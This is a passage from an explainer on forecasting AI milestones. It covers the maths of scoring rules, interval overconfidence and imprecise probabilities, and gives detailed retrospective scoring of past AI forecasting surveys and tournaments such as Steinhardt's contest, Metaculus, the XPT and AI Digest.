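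The 30% should be the probability she would give without the argument, perhaps from base rates or a panel. The calculation is then a linear pool in which the argument's weight is the chance that it is sound. If she has already given other methods some weight because her trend model might be wrong, she shouldn't make the full allowance for that possibility again.

### What an extreme probability costs

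The log score shows how much a forecaster risks by moving closer to certainty. If she says 99% instead of 90% and the event happens, her score improves by ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.095. If it doesn't happen, her score worsens by ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.303. It takes about 24 successes to make up for one failure. She therefore gains on average only if the true probability q satisfies

0.095q > 2.303(1 − q)

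which means q must be above about 96%. The same calculation for other moves gives these thresholds:

| Move | Worth making under the log score if the true probability exceeds | Under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 90% to 95% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| 90% to 99% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.45% |

The same thresholds apply in the other direction, so lowering a forecast from 10% to 1% improves the expected log score only if the true probability is below about 4%.

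A forecaster who ignores the chance that her argument is wrong can lose all the benefit of having a good argument. If the argument gives 99% and she repeats that as her own forecast when the true probability is 85%, her expected log score is about −0.70, slightly worse than the −0.69 she would get for saying 50%. Saying 85% would give her an expected score of −0.42.

### Whether ignorance means 50%

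The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, so its answer depends on how a forecaster divides the possibilities. Some people use it to give 50% to a milestone they know nothing about. If the options are "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040", each gets 50%. If they are "by 2040", "2041 to 2060", "2061 to 2100" and "later or never", the first gets only 25%. Giving 50% to every date also has implausible implications. Someone who gives 50% to AGI by 2030 and 50% to AGI by 2040 implies that it can't arrive in between.

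More careful descriptions have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a milestone will take between 5 and 20 years. If every waiting time in that range is equally likely, the chance of arrival within 10 years is 5/15, or 33%. But she could describe the same range as researchers completing between 5% and 20% of the work each year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of at least 10% a year, and so of arrival within 10 years, is 10/15, or 67%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses this puzzle using a variable X and its inverse 1/X, and gives a real example from climate science, where the time ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to how fast it falls.

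The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls objects out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There is no obvious set of equal possibilities for working out the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. A coin of unknown bias does provide one, because heads and tails differ only in their labels. AI milestones rarely have that kind of symmetry. Even Laplace's rule, which treats every success rate as equally likely, gave 12% or 40% for the same decade depending on where the count began.

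Saying 50% guarantees a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens. But if 12% of the milestones in a large group arrive on time, a forecaster who says 12% for each will average about 0.11, which is better. She should therefore use the base rate even if she knows little about the individual milestones.

An extreme probability can be right even when the evidence is thin, provided the claim is specific enough. A forecaster may expect a milestone within the next 20 years but have no idea when it will arrive. If no month stands out, each has a chance of about 0.4%, and she can be over 99% sure that the milestone won't arrive in a particular month. A low probability for one month, or for any detailed scenario, is a weak claim because it leaves room for all the alternatives. Giving 0.4% to arrival at any time in the 20 years would be a much stronger claim and would need strong evidence.

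### Intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters can also be overconfident about dates and quantities. According to Moore and Healy, people's 90% intervals for facts such as the length of the Nile contain the correct answer less than half the time. Knowing the subject may not reduce overconfidence. In an experiment with information-technology professionals and students, the professionals' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so the two groups were about equally overconfident.

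Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman's 2004 paper *Overconfidence in interval estimates* reports that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that narrow will contain the truth only about 39% of the time. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and stated their confidence, so the problem comes partly from how the question is asked.

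Several changes to the question help:

- **Asking for each end separately.** The forecaster names a year that she is 90% sure the milestone will come after, then a year that she is 90% sure it will come before. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) cites Soll and Klayman's finding that this reduces overconfidence compared with asking for one 80% interval. In one comparison, the hit rate rose from 39% to 57%.
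- **Asking for the confidence last.** The forecaster gives a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, and only then says how sure she is that the range contains the truth. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of experts in which this procedure produced a hit rate of 68.1% for 80% intervals.
- **Asking about the whole range.** The forecaster divides all possible outcomes into bins and gives each a probability. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe this as a recent and promising suggestion.

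None of these hit rates reaches 80%, and the last method has a further weakness. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found that people's distributions roughly matched how much the outcomes varied, but people left out their uncertainty about where the distribution should be centred. They knew they lacked this information but did not know how to allow for it.

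A forecaster who extrapolates a trend makes the same mistake if she allows for ordinary variation around her trend line but not for the chance that a different line is correct.

If a forecaster's past intervals were only 40% as wide as necessary, she should widen an interval from 2029 to 2039 to about 25 years. But she should check her own record before widening every interval by that factor, because an unnecessarily wide interval is less useful and scores worse.

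### The case for and against imprecise probabilities

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 43% probability may feel that the number is too exact for the evidence. Some philosophers think she should hold a range instead, such as 24% to 55%. This view, called imprecise probability, represents her belief as a set of probability functions. Each function gives the milestone a precise probability, but the functions may differ, so the set may not give a single answer.

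The main argument for giving a range of probabilities is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. For example, a precise forecaster gives heads 50% both for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for an untossed coin that could have any bias. An imprecise forecaster can give a range close to 50% for the first coin and a range from 0% to 100% for the second. Using ranges also lets forecasters suspend judgement, and explains why many people would rather bet on the first coin.

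Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference shows in how far each probability moves when new evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule, one toss landing heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 50.5% for the first coin, but to 67% for the second. A forecaster who gives a precise probability can therefore describe the weight of her evidence by saying how much a given result would change that probability. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin.

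Imprecise probabilities have their own difficulties. If a forecaster starts with the full range from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence can never narrow it, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability. A narrower starting range avoids this problem. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would move a forecaster from a range of 10% to 60% to a range of 69% to 97%.

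New evidence can also make a precise probability imprecise. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a true statement on the heads side of a fair coin and its opposite on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. The forecaster has no idea which statement is true, so her probability for each ranges from 0% to 100%. Before the toss, her probability of heads is exactly 50%. After the toss, she sees which statement is facing up. The coin landed heads only if that statement is true, so her probability of heads now ranges from 0% to 100% too. Either statement would have had this effect, so she knows before looking that she will become less certain. Supporters of imprecise probabilities accept that this is strange, but argue that each member of the imaginary committee has updated correctly.

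Using a range of probabilities to make decisions creates another problem, which Elga illustrated with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if a forecaster's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, each bet on its own has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so the forecaster may refuse both. Some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both, though critics say at least one of them leads to odd choices in other cases.

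Even if this dispute remains unsettled, a range can help readers see how much the answer depends on disputable choices. But a very wide range can't guide a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies risk management to AI, notes that probabilities in this field are often imprecise and contested, but unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. A range also has no ordinary Brier or log score, and a forecaster who always says 0% to 100% will never be wrong. Forecasters should therefore publish a single probability with the range.

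### Ways of stating confidence

Climate scientists rate how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree. Under the guidance, confidence should not be read as a probability, and authors should not use "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, when they merely lack knowledge.

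Each format leaves something out:

| Format | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Point probability | 43% by the end of 2028 | How much evidence supports it, and what happens after 2028 |
| Interval of dates | 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2045 | How likely each part of the interval is |
| Range of probabilities | 24% to 55% by the end of 2028 | Which number to score or use in a decision |
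| Likelihood and confidence | "About as likely as not, low confidence" | The difference between 35% and 65% |

A forecaster who gives an interval of dates also needs to give a probability that the milestone never happens. If that probability is more than 10%, an 80% interval with 10% on each side has no upper end.

The IPCC's rules call for a probability only when confidence is high or very high, which would be too strict for most AI milestones and would rule out nearly every forecast of AGI. This prevents false precision, but it also leaves nothing to score, and a reader who has to make a decision will invent her own number. For AI, it is better to publish the probability with a frank description of the evidence. AI forecasters can easily adopt another of the IPCC's recommendations. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise members of a group to write down their own estimates before discussing them,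 because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident.

The forecaster with the three methods could apply all this to the question about AI-written research papers. Her two pooling methods gave 42% and 45%, so she chooses 43%. Other reasonable weights give between 24% and 55%. She also says what would change her mind, and checks that the changes fit her current forecast. If she sees a one-in-three chance of a result that would raise it to 65%, its absence should lower it to 32%, because a third of 65% plus two thirds of 32% is 43%. Her published forecast might read:

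This forecast, made on 30 November 2026, gives the AI system a 43% chance of writing at least 10 acceptable papers in the 20-paper trial, if an independent organisation publishes the trial by 31 December 2028. It combines a base rate of 12% (weight 0.2), a trend model at 70% (weight 0.5) and an expert panel at 25% (weight 0.3). Other reasonable weights give 24% to 55%. The evidence is limited and agreement is low. The trend model relies on tests that are shorter and tidier than real research, and the panel is much more doubtful than the model. If such trials continue every year, there is a 10% chance of a first success before July 2027 and a 10% chance of none by the end of 2045. Five acceptable papers out of 20 in an independent trial by the end of 2027, which has a one-in-three chance of happening, would raise the forecast to 65%. Otherwise it will fall to 32%.

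## Scoring AI forecasts that have come due

Once a question has an answer, anyone can score the forecasts about it. Researchers and forecasters have done this for a few hundred questions about AI, on subjects from poker to company revenue. But if the questions are few or badly chosen, the scores can make forecasters look better or worse than they are.

### Traps in reading a track record

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of 20 independent events. She should expect 18 to happen, but even if she is perfectly calibrated, 16 or fewer will happen about 13% of the time. Luck can also hide overconfidence. If the events she calls 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, she still has a 41% chance of seeing at least 17 happen, which would look consistent with good calibration.

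AI questions often share causes, which makes a record worth less than its length suggests. If every pair among n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20/6.7, or about three.

Scoring too early causes a different problem. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can come true early, but it can't fail until the end of 2030. Suppose 100 such questions concern different milestones, and half of the milestones will arrive in time. One forecaster says 50% for each and another says 90%. By the end of 2026, 20 milestones have arrived:

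| Forecast for every milestone | Brier score on the 20 settled by 2026 | Brier score on all 100 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Scoring forecasts before their deadline strongly favours the overconfident forecaster. The same happens with questions about the best result by a certain date, because a forecast can be proved too low as soon as a new record passes it, but can't be proved too high until the deadline. The simplest remedy is to wait until the deadline has passed and then score all the questions that share it together. If that takes too long, the scorer can compare the number of early successes with the number each forecaster expected by then, provided the forecasters also gave probabilities for earlier dates.

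Forecasters may be tempted to score their predictions before they are due. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra graded ten of her predictions for 2026 five months early, partly because she thought one had already failed. She had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

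A list of hits and misses without probabilities can't test calibration. The annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and, by its own grading, had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties, and readers don't know which they were.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

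Scoring dated predictions before the predicted event happens can reveal only failures. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. By 2012, 15 of those 95 had failed. Human-level AI hadn't arrived, so none could have succeeded yet, and the 15 failures don't indicate whether the other 80 dates were too early or too late.

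Armstrong and Sotala therefore looked at how far away people had predicted human-level AI to be. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The failed predictions had a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes researchers' work seem relevant but is too distant for them to be proved wrong during their careers. Another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, did not fit the data, as only 12 of 55 predictions were within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

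The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had apparently read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people were in both groups, including I. J. Good, who had proposed the log score. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by the predictor's field:

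| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although the data are sparse. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection moves a group's median date about two decades earlier, and that voluntary public statements are up to a decade more optimistic than survey answers.

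### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The first AI Impacts survey included 32 narrower milestones, and some of the forecasts came due within a few years. Researchers estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with the state of AI in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to build the system, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

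He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, when the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. Grouping the milestones by the probabilities he used gives:

| Probability | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

Levermore usually rounded down to the nearest of the three probabilities. A milestone given a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%, so the researchers look more pessimistic in the first row than they were.

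A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. However, someone who knew only that AI would meet 31% of the milestones, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. By Murphy's decomposition, this is because the researchers' discrimination lowered their score by 0.021, but their miscalibration, some of it due to the rounding, raised it by 0.018. About 70% of the discrimination comes from one milestone, winning the World Series of Poker.

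To test whether the researchers knew which tasks were easier, Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the milestones and got a score of 0.31. This was a single unlucky draw, and the average over all possible reassignments would be about 0.27, so the researchers had some skill, but less than his comparison suggests. He also found that their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times as close (0.29).

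All these figures depend on his judgement of what AI could do. His 90% interval for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. A judge who also counted two milestones he rejected (translating as well as bilingual people and getting high marks for a school essay) would have calculated a score of 0.26. He judged that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

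### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Benchmark scores leave less room for such judgements. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*:

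| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and on the logit scale it rose nearly four times as much as forecast.

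But the 50.3% score was published on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single breakthrough can produce a jump like this. A forecaster who expects one but doesn't know when it will come should give substantial probability to both low and high scores.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which used software without this limit. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

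Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution for that benchmark. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MATH result was within the distribution given by Hypermind's forecasters, but the MMLU result was again far outside theirs.

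He had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the causes of the improvement on MATH but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He acknowledges that two questions are very few. One participant in the Hypermind contest also pointed out a problem with comparing forecasters on such questions. They had skipped MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

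### Metaculus's AI questions

According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a tournament that Metaculus ran with the AI Index collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019. The tournament's early Brier score was 0.146, much better than the 0.207 that Metaculus later reported for 64 AI questions. But many of the 100 questions were still open, and those that resolve first can be unusually easy.

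For forecasts of a quantity, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). After rescaling the possible values to run from 0 to 1, the score is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or lower, and the second term is 1 if the actual value was x or lower and 0 otherwise. The result is the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold, so lower is better. On 88 AI questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value as equally likely.

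Metaculus also publishes a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result, making it more confident. It beat the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.182, but did slightly worse on quantities, with a CRPS of 0.103. A Metaculus researcher noted that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI quantities it forecast worst, and that extremizing increased this overconfidence.

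Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined whether forecasts overestimated or underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of those 69, he found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the true value fell. If forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

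Across all the questions, Prieto found no clear departure from an even spread, but pooling them had hidden errors in opposite directions. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could have been chance.

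Prieto thinks some of these indicators may not be very informative about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the lag between benchmarks and other indicators may not have lasted.

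His results also suggest that some of the intervals were too narrow. When forecasters were too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would be between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Their accuracy was modest overall. Their log score averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, where higher is better and zero is no better than treating all values as equally likely.

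### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared superforecasters with specialists on the same questions. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

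Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

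| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The probabilities they gave to the three benchmark outcomes are harder to interpret, because they depend on how wide a range of scores counts as the same outcome. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, since both answered the same questions.

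The size of the experts' advantage depends on how independent the four results are. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four probably resulted from rapid progress in language models, and if they count as one event, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

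The Olympiad question is also an example of the early-scoring trap. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could be scored by mid-2025 only if AI had won by then. Without the Olympiad question, the averages are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. The superforecasters still do clearly worse, but a fair summary should not rely too heavily on the Olympiad result, the most striking of the four.

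Some of the superforecasters' error came from missing recent news. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. A model had just scored 50.3%, the result that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters, but many superforecasters appear not to have accounted for it. They raised their forecasts in later stages, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress, but their final forecasts were still too low.

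Experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

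Experts were too optimistic on two questions about climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This is a reason for caution in using the AI questions to judge who forecasts technology best.

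Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Assuming no change would have done badly on MATH, where the score rose more than most people expected. A forecaster should therefore compare her forecasts with the simple rule that suits the question, which for an AI benchmark is usually the trend.

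The median forecast was much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, by about one standard deviation. Suppose five people give 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 53% to an event that doesn't happen. Their individual Brier scores average 0.077, but their median forecast of 10% scores 0.01. There was weak evidence that the tournament's medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. Combining forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, so it could not remove most participants' shared tendency to expect too little from AI. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about long-term risks.

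### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey were very different from the tournament's participants. Most came from the website's own audience, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Starting figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
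|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
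| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median benchmark forecasts were fairly close to the actual results, except on Cybench, where many respondents had expected companies to hide high scores. The match on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because the 40% median combines forecasts made before the o3 announcement, which were far too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high.

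Some results were also less certain than they appear. The score used to resolve the RE-Bench question covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which doubled the apparent error. Every question was optional, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, so the medians may also come from different sets of people.

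Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, and the same growth from the correct starting figure would give about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains only 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by about 4.8 times in a year. Respondents overestimated the rise in public concern, which grew by about half when they had expected it to increase at least fourfold.

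Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Leaving out persuasion, which OpenAI stopped rating, the median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. But OpenAI decided all three ratings, so the outcomes aren't independent and amount to little more than one observation.

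Cotra came third in the survey, but with a different mix of errors. She reports in a post for Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, forecasting only about $17 billion. She had expected people to more often underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate usefulness. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later, so one year of results gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term dates.

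### LEAP forecasts and Todd's tally

LEAP's experts and superforecasters have so far also tended to expect too little progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Todd, who is on the panel, published a wider comparison on 24 October:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
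| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most panelists | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most panelists 4% | 5.7% |
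| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

METR published the new time-horizon result three days before the survey closed. The horizon had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If it had doubled every 196 days, METR's average rate for the 50% horizon since 2019, it would have reached about 3.7 hours by the end of the year, or 5.8 hours at the faster rate since 2023. The panel's medians were therefore close to the slower trend, while Todd's forecast of six hours was close to the faster one.

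All five forecasts look too low, but four of them are for the end of 2026. Results could already have exceeded those four by October, but such a list can't include year-end forecasts that prove too high until January. Todd does mention that most panelists were right about employment and GDP, on which AI had not yet had large effects.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He counts three of his own five forecasts as inside his intervals and two as outside, both much too low. If these were independent 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. But only one of his three successes, on work tasks, had come due. His time horizon and revenue forecasts were still open, and he thought his revenue forecast of $225 billion might be too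 high. His tally supports the claim that he underestimated benchmarks, but it can't yet show how well calibrated he is.

### The pattern, and why a good median is not enough

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress more often than they have overestimated it, especially in mathematics. Clear exceptions include image recognition under adversarial attack in 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. *AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress, and by its authors' own assessment, its early predictions were also somewhat too fast. Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament both included MATH and MMLU, so the rapid improvement of language models after 2021 counts against forecasters in both.

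Forecast errors were more mixed for AI's effects outside benchmarks. Forecasters overestimated the number of research papers and the level of public concern, but greatly underestimated revenue. Someone who concluded from the Metaculus results that benchmark progress always outpaces commercial success would have forecast 2025 revenue poorly.

For a forecaster who has repeatedly been too low on benchmarks, extending the upper end of her intervals is usually safer than raising all her medians. A higher upper end allows for another jump like the one on MATH without assuming that every benchmark will have one. Raising all the medians would have made the AI Digest median worse on SWE-bench Verified and hardly helped on RE-Bench or FrontierMath.

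A median close to the result does not show that she already has the right intervals. Suppose two people matched the AI Digest medians on FrontierMath and Cybench, but one gave very narrow 80% intervals and the other gave wide ones. With the interval score, which adds ten times the size of any miss to the width, they would get:

| | Narrow interval | Score | Wide interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
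| FrontierMath (result 40.7%) | 38–42% | 4 | 10–70% | 60 |
| Cybench (result 82%) | 60–64% | 184 | 32–92% | 60 |
| Total | | 188 | | 120 |

The first person looks far better when scored on FrontierMath alone, but adding one more question reverses the order. Using the spread of 421 people's forecasts doesn't solve this problem. The spread measures how much people disagree, which may be more or less than each person's own uncertainty.

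Testing whether forecast intervals are calibrated takes many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A forecaster can also keep her own record by noting the percentile of her forecast distribution at which each result fell. If far more than a tenth of the results are above her 90th percentile, her upper limits are too low, even if her medians look good.

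## Judging confident forecasts that cannot yet be scored

A 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 are both hard to test, because the outcome will come late, happen only once, or lack an agreed way of deciding it. Someone who has to act on such a forecast now can look for indirect evidence, such as the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner, early signs that favour one forecast over another, how the forecaster changes their mind, and whether their probabilities are consistent with each other. All of these help a little, though usually less than people hope.

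### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term judgments to trust. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

The more accurate participants did not lean towards higher or lower risks, so their accuracy can't help a reader choose between the higher and lower estimates. This doesn't show that skill is useless for long-run questions. The test was also fairly weak, because 38 settled questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If skill explains a quarter of the variation in participants' scores and luck explains the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as 0.3 × √0.25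 = 0.15, which is barely detectable with 169 people.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but some may do little to show which group forecast better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did (99% against 91%).

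### What studies of long-range forecasts found

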